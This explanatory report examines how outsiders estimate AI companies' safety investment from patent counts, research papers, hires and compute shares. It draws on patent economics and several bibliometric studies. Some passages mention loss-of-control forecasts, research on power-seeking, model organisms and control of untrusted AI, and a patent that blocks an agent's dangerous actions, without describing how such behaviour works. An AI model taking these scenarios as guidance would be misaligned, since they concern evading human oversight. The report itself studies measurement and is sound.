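# Patents, papers and hires as evidence of what AI companies invest in safety

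## What safety investment is and how it leaves a public record

Safety investment is the money, staff time and computing power that a company devotes to making its AI systems less likely to cause harm. It covers both safety research and routine work, such as running the filters that block dangerous requests. The companies that build the most capable models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish little about how much they invest, so outsiders count the patents, research papers and hires they can see.

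Regulators have perhaps the best-developed reason for wanting to know how much AI companies really invest in safety, because economic theory gives grounds to expect too little investment. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider selling access to a language model to several competing firms. When the provider makes the language model safer, those firms have fewer accidents to pay for, but the provider recovers only part of that gain through its fees. It may therefore invest less than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole. Tsoy's model covers everyday failures such as toxic output or bad legal advice, but not catastrophes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) raises a similar concern for a different reason, which is that exploratory safety research costs a lot up front and benefits people who paid nothing for it. Neither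 argument gives the size of the shortfall at any actual company, which can't be worked out without knowing what the company invests.

Forecasters want to know what share of their computing power, or compute, AI companies actually devote to safety research, because that share can substantially change the results of forecasting models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes a company that divides its compute between safety research, serving customers, and capability research, which is meant to make AI systems more able or more efficient. One scenario starts from a 75 percent chance that humans lose control of AI. Moving some compute from customers to safety research, with the extra effort concentrated early, lowers that chance to 51 percent. Gan takes the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and says that the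 results follow from that example's judgments and are not estimates.

An investor has to weigh the cost of safety work against the accidents, fines and lost customers it might prevent. A job seeker may find it frustrating to join a big safety team with few chips, because researchers without compute cannot find out which of their ideas work (Tadepalli, 2026, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*).

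Company accounts mostly don't show how much a company invests in safety, because they sort spending by what the company bought and not by its purpose. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, broke down spending at Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, into research compute, other compute, staff, and everything else. That scheme has no category for safety, and for Anthropic the group could not even separate out staff costs. Safety spending would be hard to identify even in more detailed accounts, because companies use the same chips for safety and other work. Gan quotes a securities filing in which Anthropic calls its chips "a single, fungible pool", shared between building models, studying them, serving customers and running the company's own tools. The invoice for a chip looks the same whether the company uses it to train a new model or to test that model's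 safeguards.

### Money, people, chips and lost sales

Money is the most familiar unit of safety investment, but also the vaguest. A safety budget already covers staff and compute, so adding it to a safety headcount counts the staff twice. Spending can also rise without any extra work being done, for example if salaries for safety researchers double.

Staff time is closer to what most people mean by effort, and job adverts and staff profiles give some indication of it. But people split their weeks between projects, and AI systems now do part of the work. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that its own model, Claude, led about 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Headcounts don't include that work, which shows up as compute instead.

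Compute has the advantage that outsiders might one day be able to check it. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI development. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants companies to report regularly how they use compute and outside auditors to check the reports. In the September disclosure, Anthropic put safety research at about 6 percent of its AI R&D compute (the computing power it uses to develop AI rather than serve customers) for one week in July. The company also warned, according to IT之家, that safety research often needs far less compute than training a frontier model. That seems right, so a company could assign a large part of its researchers to safety and still show a single-digit share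 of compute.

Labour and compute also can't simply replace each other. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress in AI software is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling labour alone raises progress by about 46 percent, doubling compute alone raises it by about 37 percent, and doubling both doubles it. The exponents describe AI research in general, and safety work may well depend more on people, but headcount alone or chip count alone is still a less complete measure of investment than it seems.

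A company also gives up revenue when it delays or restricts a product for safety. This falls outside the definition above, since the company spends nothing, but it is a real cost of safety and possibly a large one. In Gan's model, a company that halves the share of compute going to capability research finishes an 18-month development period 4.1 months late. Gan measures the delay in services that customers lose, not in dollars, because the model contains no prices. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy is a real example. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the AI industry, summed up its core as a promise to stop building tools whose capabilities outstrip the company's ability to control them. Anthropic later loosened the pledge to compete with other AI companies, which suggests that it expected keeping the pledge to be expensive.

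When a company delays releasing a model out of caution, the delay produces no patent, paper or hire. It may cost the company millions, but it doesn't appear in the research records that outsiders count. Outsiders who notice the delay may be unable to tell whether the reason was caution or an ordinary engineering problem.

### Level and share

The level of safety investment is its absolute amount, in dollars, researcher-years or chips. The share is that amount as a fraction of some total. The two can move in opposite directions, and probably often do at fast-growing companies. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent share gives safety twice as much compute after half a year and four times as much after a full year. If the share fell by half over that year, the level would still double. The level measures whether more safety work is going on, while the share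 measures whether safety is keeping pace with capability research.

A share also depends on its denominator. Gan's starting allocation gives 50 percent of compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Safety therefore gets 5 percent of all compute but 9 percent of research compute, and a company could honestly report either number. Gan recounts that OpenAI promised in 2023 that, over four years, it would use 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date on aligning superintelligence. Although stated as a percentage, this was a pledge of a fixed level of compute, because "to date" excluded any chips the company bought later.

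### Why no boundary is neutral

All of these figures depend on what counts as safety work, and much of that work also improves the product. In training on human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and the company trains the model towards the ones they prefer. This makes the model less abusive, better at refusing dangerous requests and more useful. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke to Fortune of "synergies" between the company's safety work and models that appeal to businesses.

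Tsoy counts such training as safety investment and measures it in data points collected, a unit that no annual report uses. Anthropic's 6 percent figure, by contrast, excludes work that serves both safety and capability, as well as the compute that runs its safety classifiers (automatic filters on what goes in and out of a model). Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, offer a mock disclosure in which safeguard classifiers take 4 percent of compute and research other than capability research takes another 4 percent. A careful reader could correctly report the share spent on safety as either 4 or 8 percent.

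A definition's purpose affects how much it includes. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a rule for capping capability work, so they would rather label harmless work as capability than miss real capability work. That is sensible for a cap, but using the rule to measure safety investment would give a figure that is too low. ETO, a Georgetown University project that maps research fields, deliberately defines AI safety broadly to include many plausible ideas of it, and treats its totals as estimates.

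### The records

A patent is a right, granted by a government for a limited term, to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. In return, the owner has to describe the invention publicly. Patent offices usually publish applications about 18 months after filing, whether or not they later grant the patent, so the public record leaves out the newest applications and includes some that will never be granted.

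A preprint is a research paper that its authors post online before other researchers have reviewed it. A conference paper has passed such a review and been accepted at a scientific meeting. In computer science, conference papers often carry as much weight as journal articles do in other fields. The same work commonly appears as a preprint and then, months later, as a conference paper, so a careless counter will count it twice. Bibliometrics is the statistical study of publications, including their number, authors, subjects and citations.

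Investment is an input to research, so measuring it directly means measuring inputs such as spending, staff and compute, whereas patents and papers are outputs. Hires are also inputs, although a job advert is only indirect evidence of one. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends that companies track researcher headcount, the distribution of compute and the share of spending that goes to capital, for the related purpose of seeing how far AI has taken over AI research. Outsiders mostly have to rely on outputs. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores the promise to advance safety research by whether a company produces research or develops research tools. A company could fail that test despite spending heavily if it kept all its results private, or pass it by releasing a single inexpensive tool.

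Even if safety outputs were recorded perfectly, they would not rise in proportion to investment. Gan assumes that half of what a company learns about safety needs no dedicated compute and that the other half has diminishing returns. Under those assumptions, doubling safety's share of compute from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. The numbers are illustrative, but any diminishing returns would make outputs grow more slowly than investment.

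### From effort to count

The path from a company's effort to the number in an outsider's spreadsheet has several links, and they multiply:

records counted = effort × results per unit of effort × disclosure rate × fraction found and correctly labelled + false positives

Effort can be measured in any unit, though researcher-years are the easiest to picture. Results per unit of effort is then the number of finished pieces of work per researcher-year. The disclosure rate is the fraction of a company's finished work of a given kind that it makes public. The next term depends on the person counting, who will miss some public work and mislabel some of the rest. False positives are records that the counter mistakes for safety work.

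Take two invented companies, each with 100 researcher-years of safety research behind it.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Effort (researcher-years) | 100 | 100 |
| Results per researcher-year | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Finished results | 50 | 50 |
| Disclosure rate | 80% | 40% |
| Public results | 40 | 20 |
| Fraction found and correctly labelled | 90% | 45% |
| Safety records found | 36 | 9 |
| False positives | 4 | 1 |
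| **Records counted** | **40** | **10** |

The count for A is four times the count for B, although both companies put the same effort into safety. One factor of two comes from disclosure, because A publishes 80 percent of its finished work and B publishes 40 percent. The other comes from the counter, who searches only an index of papers. This search misses the half of B's public safety work that appears on a company blog and finds 90 percent of the rest. The false positives happen to keep the ratio at exactly four. An analyst who knew A's rates and assumed that B's were the same would credit B with 25 researcher-years, a quarter of the true figure.

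Unlike the other terms, false positives add to the count instead of multiplying it. Four of them hardly matter at a company with hundreds of real safety papers, but they would be the entire count at a company with no safety research.

Comparing a company with its own past is safer than comparing it with a rival, at least in principle. If the middle links stay fixed, they cancel, and a doubling in correctly labelled records means a doubling in effort. But the links can shift without anyone outside noticing. Suppose B starts posting its blog articles as preprints as well. The counter now finds 18 of its 20 public results, and the count goes from 10 to 19, even though B's staff have worked no extra hours. AI tools that let the same staff finish twice as many papers would have much the same effect by raising the number of results per unit of effort. That link may be the hardest to hold fixed,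 since Claude's share of Anthropic's research work went from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months.

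## What patent counts reveal about research spending, and why they reveal little about AI safety

Most American firms did not publish their spending on research and development (R&D) until the 1970s, so economists often estimated research effort from patents, which had been recorded since the nineteenth century. These estimates are a useful benchmark because economists could eventually compare patent counts with actual R&D budgets, a check that outsiders can't yet make for AI safety.

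### Patents as a noisy sign of research

Griliches (1990), in *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators*, sets out the model behind much of this work. A firm spends an amount R on research and gains an amount K of new, economically valuable knowledge. Nobody can observe K, but anyone can look up P, the number of patents the firm applies for. In its simplest form the model is:

K = R + u

P = aK + v

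The term u covers luck, differences in efficiency, and informal research outside the R&D budget. The term v covers anything that changes the number of patents without changing the firm's knowledge, such as a new head of legal who is keen on patents. Substituting for K gives P = aR + au + v.

Griliches mainly wanted to estimate knowledge (K), and patents are promising for that purpose because luck in research raises both knowledge and patents. Patents should therefore track knowledge better than they track research spending (R). They are less useful to an outsider trying to estimate a company's R, because luck is then another source of noise. If a safety team has a lucky year, its patents go up just as they would if the company had hired more people.

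The number a is the propensity to patent, meaning how many patents a company seeks for a given amount of research. It varies, though the model treats it as fixed. Car and aircraft makers, for example, patent far less than expected from their R&D. In the United States, domestic patent applications stayed roughly flat between 1954 and 1987, while companies' R&D spending grew by about 5 percent a year after inflation. Griliches could not establish whether firms had become less interested in patents or research had become less productive.

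### Comparing firms and following one firm

In *Patents and R&D at the Firm Level*, Pakes and Griliches (1980) tested how closely patents followed R&D at 121 large American corporations between 1968 and 1975. They dated each patent by the year the firm applied for it, and compared the count with the firm's R&D spending in that year and the five years before. Measured by squared partial correlation, differences in R&D accounted for at least 80 percent of the differences in patenting across firms, but only 20 to 30 percent of the changes within a firm over time. The within-firm figure ranged from 11 percent in machinery to about 50 percent in office and computing equipment.

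Later work did not change the picture much. Griliches gives typical values of 0.9 across firms and 0.3 within a firm. If we treat both figures as squares of a simple correlation, knowing a firm's patent count reduces the standard error of an estimate of its R&D by 68 percent when comparing firms, but by only 16 percent when comparing years at the same firm.

Several things could explain the weak relation within firms. Pakes and Griliches could not tell whether research yields results irregularly or whether firms patent a different proportion of their inventions each year. Griliches adds that firms tend to patent early in a project but spend most of their R&D money later, on development, so the budget can rise or fall without any change in the amount of invention. Something similar probably happens at AI companies, where one big training run can change the total R&D budget.

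A rise in one company's patents suggests a much smaller rise in its R&D spending. Griliches reports that when researchers use changes in a firm's patents to predict changes in its R&D, they get a coefficient of about 0.1 to 0.2. A 10 percent rise in patents therefore goes with a rise of only 1 to 2 percent in R&D, and a doubling of patents with a rise of roughly 7 to 15 percent. Griliches warns against using this coefficient to study returns to scale, because randomness in the patent series lowers it. But an outsider estimating R&D from patents faces the same randomness, so the low figure is the right one for that purpose.

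Griliches thinks a sudden, very large jump in one firm's patent applications is good evidence that the value of its research programme has changed, but that smaller changes aren't very informative.

### What a patent is worth

Patents also differ enormously in value. In 1957 Barkev Sanders and his associates surveyed the owners of a random 2 percent of the patents issued in three earlier years. Griliches reports that patents that were in use and had made money brought in an average of $577,000, but a median of about $25,000. When he included patents that had lost money, earned nothing or not yet come into use, the average fell to about $112,000 and the median to around zero. European data on which patents owners paid to renew show a similar pattern, with 5 to 10 percent of patents accounting for half of the total value.

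This makes a patent count a very poor guide to the value of a firm's inventions. Suppose patents arrive at random and the standard deviation of their values is 3.6 times the average, the upper end of the estimates Griliches uses. The number of patents then explains 1/(1 + 3.6²), or about 7 percent, of the variation in their total value.

Differences in patents' value matter less for estimating investment, since a worthless patent may have taken as much work as a valuable one. In Manuel Trajtenberg's research on CT scanners, which Griliches describes, plain patent counts were more closely related to firms' R&D spending, while counts weighted by citations were more closely related to the benefit to users. Plain counts are therefore probably better for estimating effort.

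### Why firms often choose secrecy

A patent forces its owner to publish the invention, which many firms would rather avoid. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a 1994 survey of 1,478 R&D labs in American manufacturing, which asked managers what share of their innovations each of several methods had effectively protected. For new products, secrecy and lead time (a head start over competitors) each scored just over 50 percent, and patents came last among the major methods. For new processes (ways of making things), secrecy scored clearly highest. Rivals can't easily see inside a factory, whereas they can buy a product and take it apart. A patent holder also can't easily see whether a rival's factory is copying the patented process.

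When managers explained why they had not patented a recent invention, they most often said that competitors could legally invent around the patent. Many also mentioned having to disclose information, which 24 percent called their most important reason. One chemical company executive asked whether a patent would "teach our competitors and give the shop away."

The labs nevertheless applied for patents on 49 percent of their new products and 31 percent of their new processes. For products, the rate ranged from under 15 percent in industries such as food and steel to over two thirds in drugs and medical equipment. Two labs with the same number of inventions could therefore differ more than fourfold in their patent counts because one made steel and the other made drugs.

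Firms also patent for reasons that have little to do with the invention. In a survey by Cohen and colleagues, 96 percent of respondents said they wanted their latest product patent to prevent copying, but 82 percent also wanted to block rivals from patenting something related, and 59 percent wanted to prevent lawsuits. Only 28 percent wanted licensing revenue. In industries such as electronics, where one product may contain hundreds of patentable parts, firms use patents to negotiate deals that let each side use the other's technology. A firm that expects to be sued has a reason to file more patents even if its research budget stays flat.

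The survey is over thirty years old and covers manufacturing, so applying it to AI takes some extrapolation. Still, a method for training a model to behave safely looks much more like a process than a product, because it changes how the company makes the model and competitors can't work it out from the finished service. If AI companies think as those managers did, they probably patent such methods rarely.

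### The counts for AI companies

IFI Claims' *Inventing AI* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells patent data, gives these figures for AI patent applications in 2025:

| Company | US applications | Worldwide applications |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 682 | 2,162 |
| Google | 671 | 1,672 |
| OpenAI | 27 | 35 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 8 |
| xAI | none found | none found |
| DeepSeek | none found | none found |

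The IFI Claims figures probably count applications that patent offices published in 2025, although IFI Claims writes that companies "filed" them that year. Applications are usually published 18 months after filing, so most of those filed in 2025 would still have been unpublished when the analysis came out in July 2026. If so, companies mostly filed the applications in the table between mid-2023 and mid-2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic were much smaller.

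On these numbers, Google applied for 25 times as many US patents as OpenAI and 96 times as many as Anthropic. It's hard to believe that its research effort was larger by similar factors. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, built a model that rivalled ChatGPT and apparently patented none of it. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has said that "patents are for the weak". In Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026), a manager at IFI Claims says that some AI companies build large portfolios, while others keep a few defensive patents or rely on trade secrets. These companies seem to differ so much in how readily they patent that the strong relation economists found across manufacturers can't be applied to them.

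SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, holds the most generative AI patents, according to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. It has 2,985 patent families (groups of filings on the same invention), against 1,083 for Google's parent company, Alphabet. SoftBank filed almost all of its patent families in 2023. WIPO reasonably connects the surge with SoftBank's turn towards AI, but few people would conclude that SoftBank does almost three times as much generative AI research as Alphabet.

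Sources disagree on how many patents the smaller companies have. WIPO counts 35 OpenAI filings worldwide as of late 2025, while IFI Claims counts 35 in 2025 alone. Both could be right only if OpenAI had filed nothing before 2025, but IFI Claims had found a few filings about two years earlier. *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026), by PatentVest, a firm that analyses patents for investors, counts 69 patent families in July 2026. OpenAI filed 49 itself and acquired the other 20 by buying two start-ups, the chip designer Rain and the database company Rockset. PatentVest estimates that the 69 families contain only 34 to 36 distinct inventions, because OpenAI often files the same invention in several forms.

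The counts vary even more for Anthropic. Lumenci's *Anthropic Patent Portfolio Analysis* (2025) counts 61 patents, GreyB counts 39, and PatentVest counts about 17 families. Some of this gap may come from counting documents instead of families. PatentVest also finds that Anthropic originally filed only about one of its families and acquired nearly all the rest, some of which began at IBM before Anthropic existed. Acquired patents come from someone else's research, so a count that includes them measures Anthropic's purchases as well as its own inventions.

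Counts this small would be noisy even if everyone agreed on them. Pakes and Griliches studied corporations that averaged about 71 patents a year, and left out firms with very small R&D programmes because their patents followed a different pattern. If a company files an average of seven patents a year, chance alone will typically move the figure by two or three in either direction. A rise from seven to ten is a 43 percent increase, but it would be almost no evidence of a real change.

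### What OpenAI's patents cover

According to WIPO, OpenAI's patents protect product features such as image generation, code generation and text editing, not the basic design of its models. PatentVest reviewed each patent in the portfolio and agrees. It found none on model architecture, the first and largest stage of training, or alignment (getting an AI system to do what its developers intend).

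A reader might take this to mean that OpenAI has no safety patents. But PatentVest's own descriptions include at least four patents that protect people from harm in some way:

| Patent | Title | Safety function |
|---|---|---|
| US2024362421A1 | Systems and methods for language model-based content classification | Flags sexual, hateful, violent and self-harm content |
| US12387007B2 | Personally identifiable information scrubber with language models | Removes personal data from text |
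| US12406207B2 | Systems and methods for generating customized AI models | Checks whether assistants built by users comply with policy |
| US2025348183A1 | Overlay application and techniques for interfacing with a generative response engine | Blocks an AI agent's dangerous-looking actions before it takes them |

None of OpenAI's 49 self-filed patents is about safety if safety means alignment, but four of them, about 8 percent, count if safety includes filters and checks. Of those four, only the content classifier and the scrubber are mainly about preventing harm. The other two cover a tool for building assistants and a way for an agent to operate a computer, each with a safety check attached. PatentVest also relied mostly on each patent's description, which is often much broader than the legal claims that define what the owner can stop others from doing.

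OpenAI's paper *A holistic approach to undesired content detection in the real world* (2024) describes a moderation system that detects the same kinds of material as the content classifier in the patent. If both come from the same project, as seems likely, an analyst who added up patents and papers would count the work twice.

### How a search for safety patents goes wrong

Searching for an AI company's safety patents by the company's name can miss some, because patents carry the name of whichever organisation owned them at the time, which may be a subsidiary or a start-up that the company bought later. Pakes and Griliches had to check names against directories of subsidiaries and lists of mergers. But including acquired patents adds 20 patent families on chips and databases to OpenAI's count, and none of them reflects OpenAI's own choices about what to research.

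The analyst then needs a way to identify safety patents. Patent offices label each application with classification codes, and green patents have their own codes, so researchers can count them fairly easily. AI safety seems to have no such code. The codes that IFI Claims lists for the leading AI companies are for techniques, such as neural networks, language processing and image recognition. A filter for dangerous requests and a tool for writing advertisements could easily carry the same code if both use a language model.

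This is an old difficulty, because patent offices designed their codes to help examiners find similar inventions, not to help economists. Griliches mentions an American subclass for dispensing liquids that contained both a water pistol and a holy water dispenser. Researchers who used such codes to sort patents by industry once found a surge of Japanese aircraft patents when Japan hardly had an aircraft industry. The patents were for car engines, and the sorting method had assigned all engines to both the car and aircraft industries.

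Without a code, the analyst has to search by keyword. IFI Claims and its partner needed an extensive list of keywords and codes to identify patents on generative AI and on AI agents, which are much easier to define than safety. None of the four titles in the table above contains "safety" or "alignment", so a title search for those words would miss them all. A full-text search would find more, but it would also return false positives. For example, one of the chip patents that OpenAI acquired with Rain covers a way of stacking chip layers that works even when they don't line up perfectly, and engineers would naturally use the word "alignment" to describe that.

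Vocabulary also differs between companies and changes over time. Many of OpenAI's patents call its model a "generative response engine", a phrase few outsiders would think to search for. WIPO suspects that applicants have switched from "autoregressive model" to "large language model", which would make the first category appear to grow slowly and the second quickly even if the research had stayed the same. Safety terms are at least as unstable. An analyst who used the same keywords for five years could record a fall in safety patents simply because a word had become less popular.

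Because of the 18-month delay, even a perfect search in December 2026 would miss most of what companies have filed since about June 2025. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and WIPO sees the resulting wave of generative AI research in the patents of 2024 and 2025. If an AI company doubled its safety team tomorrow, the new staff's first patents would probably not be public before the second half of 2028, and the company could have cut the team again by then. The delay also makes filings appear to fall in the last year and a half of any chart arranged by filing date, because most applications from that period are still secret.

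Counting granted patents instead doesn't solve this, because the number granted depends on how quickly patent offices process applications. The number of patents granted in the United States fell through most of the 1970s, and observers worried that Americans were becoming less inventive. But Griliches shows that total applications had barely fallen. The Patent Office had fewer resources for examining them, and in 1979 it ran out of money to print the patents it had approved. An analyst should therefore count applications by filing date and ignore the most recent 18 months.

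Even after all this work, the analyst would see only the inventions a company chose to patent, and companies make that choice mostly for commercial reasons. OpenAI has pledged to use its patents only defensively. A company that wants patents as protection against lawsuits will file where lawsuits are likely, on visible and profitable features. According to PatentVest, OpenAI patents what competitors can observe and keeps the rest secret. Manufacturers described a similar practice to Cohen and colleagues in 1994.

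Many safety methods are also poor candidates for licensing. A company that charged rivals for a way of preventing dangerous behaviour might earn a little money, but it would look bad, and it would suffer along with everyone else if a rival didn't license the method and caused a disaster. Companies sometimes give such tools away. OpenAI has released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and masks personal data in text, for anyone to download and run. OpenAI also owns a patent on a personal-data scrubber, but it didn't need the patent to release Privacy Filter.

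Companies can also publish inventions instead of patenting them. Once a company has described a method in public, nobody can later patent it, and some of the manufacturers in the 1994 survey published inventions so that rivals could not patent them. OpenAI published its work on training with human feedback in research papers and did not patent it, so a patent search would miss one of the company's most influential pieces of safety-related research.

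### What a zero count implies

Finding no safety patents at a company is weak evidence that it does little safety work. How weak depends on how many patents it would have if it did a lot. If patents arrive at random and the expected number is m, the chance of finding none is e^(−m). A hypothetical AI company that rarely patents anything might average 0.5 safety patents over the period searched if it had a large safety programme, and 0.1 if it had a small one. The chance of finding none would then be 61 percent for the large programme and 90 percent for the small one. An outsider who initially thought the two equally likely should lower their estimate of the chance of a large programme from 50 to 40 percent after finding no patents.

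Anthropic reported using 6 percent of its AI R&D compute for safety. Yet the one patent family that PatentVest credits to the company's own staff covers an agent that operates a computer, so a ranking by safety patents would put Anthropic level with a company that had never hired a safety researcher.

Finding no safety patents is more informative when a company patents heavily. If a large safety programme at such a company would produce 20 safety patents on average and a small one would produce 4, even the small programme would have only about a 2 percent chance of producing none. An analyst who found none should first suspect that the search missed some. If the search was sound, the result would be strong evidence against a large programme, although the company might have a policy of keeping safety work out of its patents.

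### Where patents may still help

Patents are most likely to be informative at large, diversified firms such as Google, Microsoft, IBM and Samsung, which file hundreds of AI applications a year and have had patent departments for decades. The share of their inventions that they patent is probably steadier than at a young company that has just started filing. An analyst could also track safety patents as a share of each firm's AI patents. Unlike the total, this share doesn't change if the firm decides to patent more of everything, so using it removes at least one source of noise.

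If 2 percent of Google's 671 US applications concerned safety, that would be about 13 a year, and an analyst could not confidently distinguish a rise to 20 from chance. A rise to 40 would suggest that the company was doing more safety work, provided that it had not started patenting a larger share of that work.

Patents should also be a better measure of spending on some kinds of safety than on others. Content filters are part of the product, competitors can observe what they do, and OpenAI has patented at least one. Watermarking, which hides a detectable signal in AI-generated text or images, may be similar. It is most useful when many companies adopt the same method, so its inventor has a reason to patent it. A jump in such patents would be some evidence of more spending on product safeguards, but very little evidence about research into controlling more capable systems, which companies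 have less reason to patent.

Security patents are promising too, because technology firms have long patented security work, but they include both patents that use AI for security and patents that make AI systems themselves safer. IFI Claims cites a Microsoft patent, granted in April 2026, on using AI agents to determine whether data is malicious. This does security work for customers, but it counts as safety investment only if it also makes Microsoft's AI systems less likely to cause harm, for example by screening out data that an attacker has planted to mislead a model. An analyst would have to read the patent to find out.

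## How safety papers are counted and what the counts show

AI companies publish many more safety papers than safety patents, so chance distorts paper counts less. The counts depend more on the analyst's decisions about where to look, what to treat as safety, which company to credit for a shared paper, and whether to weight all papers equally. Each of these decisions has changed the result of a study, sometimes by a factor of two or more.

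### Where to look

Conferences publish complete lists of the papers they accept, which makes their safety papers convenient to count. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), an online tracker, covers three of the main machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Its creators used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026, based on their titles and abstracts. The model labelled 2,328 of them, or 4.2 percent, as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 (9 of 2,701 papers) to 8.3 percent in 2026 (999 of 11,979), with most of the rise after 2023. The 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

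Conference lists miss a lot of safety work. The tracker's creators say that much of it appears in workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed research, similarly warns that it may not reflect the latest work from organisations including Anthropic and OpenAI. The tracker includes only five papers on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour. Anthropic has published work of this kind on a blog, which a conference count would not cover.

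Larger databases cover more papers, but they can still omit a company's work entirely. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities, using papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Its main source was OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly work, which contained no papers from Anthropic. A count based on OpenAlex alone would therefore have shown no safety papers from a company famous for its safety research. Strauss and colleagues filled the gap by collecting papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They did not do this for Meta, so they probably missed some of its work.

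The study classed 1,178 of its 9,439 papers as safety and reliability research, 383 from companies and 795 from universities. That is 15 percent of the companies' generative AI papers and 12 percent of the universities'. The study lists 2,157 company papers and 6,104 university papers under "all generative AI", but the figures add up to 9,439 only if those totals leave out the safety papers. An analyst therefore has to add the safety papers back before dividing. Otherwise the shares come out too high, at 18 and 13 percent.

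Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, searched company websites and a preprint server for safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They first reported 61 papers, then corrected the total to 80 after finding that a fault in their code had excluded some preprints. The correction raised the count by 31 percent without any change in what the companies had done. Strauss and colleagues later reused part of this dataset, so the two studies are not fully independent, and a gap in one could easily carry over to the other.

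Company websites also have gaps. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. Finke used a language model to classify each item as safety or non-safety by its title, then fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time. The share rose at OpenAI and fell at Anthropic. Finke called the fall "very robust" and concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company mostly came from its work around 2023.

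A reader then pointed out that Anthropic puts much of its safety research on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not searched. The reader listed 15 missing items and said there were many others. If, say, half of the 86 posts Finke found were about safety, adding those 15 would raise the share from 50 to 57 percent. The missing posts were mostly recent, so leaving them out lowered the end of Anthropic's curve more than the beginning, which may explain much of the decline. Finke agreed that the analysis needed a second version.

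Finke acknowledged that the three collections were hard to compare. Posts on the front page of a company website are selected differently from papers in an index, and OpenAI seems to be more selective about its posts than Anthropic. DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to language models, which lowers the share of its publications that are about safety without reducing the amount of safety work.

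### What counts as safety

Delaney and colleagues used a fairly narrow definition. They counted technical research on developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, and left out governance and fixes to systems already in use. Their 80 papers clustered in a few topics:

| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Improving how models learn from human feedback | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability (translating a model's internal workings into human concepts) | 19 |
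| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning dangerous abilities | 2 |
| Model organisms | 1 |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AI systems | 0 |

The largest topic is also the most debatable to count as safety research, because work on it improves the product as well as its safety. Excluding it reduces the total from 80 papers to 49.

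The same topic shows how definitions can drift. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, the number of preprints on learning from human feedback rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, as the method stopped being a safety topic and became standard practice. Counting all of them as safety papers would show a 71-fold increase, most of which would be ordinary product development. Dropping the topic would leave out some of the most important safety research of the early 2020s. Neither choice seems right for the whole period, and switching from one to the other halfway through would create a sudden fall in the count.

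Silva and Oduro (2026) argue in *Whose Safety?* that AI safety research neglects harm to Black people. To test this, they sorted 69,290 papers into detailed topics, using papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. They counted a paper as safety if it was about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and put bias and privacy under ethics. On that definition, 2,182 papers (3.1 percent) were about safety. Readers can use the detailed topics to work out how much the share changes under other definitions.

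ETO treats unwanted bias as a safety problem. If Silva and Oduro had done the same, their 1,778 papers on fairness and discrimination would have raised the safety share to 5.7 percent. Someone who doubts that interpretability prevents much harm could instead remove the 761 interpretability papers and get 2.1 percent. Reasonable people could make either decision differently, and the safety share varies nearly threefold depending on what they choose.

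Some papers belong to both AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 conference papers with 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model check the matches. They found 2,874 papers that matched only safety keywords, 2,959 that matched only ethics keywords, and 609 that matched both. Counting those 609 as safety papers raises the safety total by 21 percent.

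The definition also affects which companies look most committed. ETO counts explainability and robustness as safety along with bias, but leaves out most work on privacy and public policy. On this definition, its figures for 2019 to 2024 give these results for large companies:

| Company | Safety papers | All AI papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 241 | 2,673 | 9% |
| Google | 363 | 4,575 | 8% |
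| Amazon | 194 | 2,456 | 8% |
| Microsoft | 326 | 4,641 | 7% |
| Meta | 124 | 1,746 | 7% |
| Tencent | 162 | 3,410 | 5% |
| Alibaba | 125 | 3,663 | 3% |

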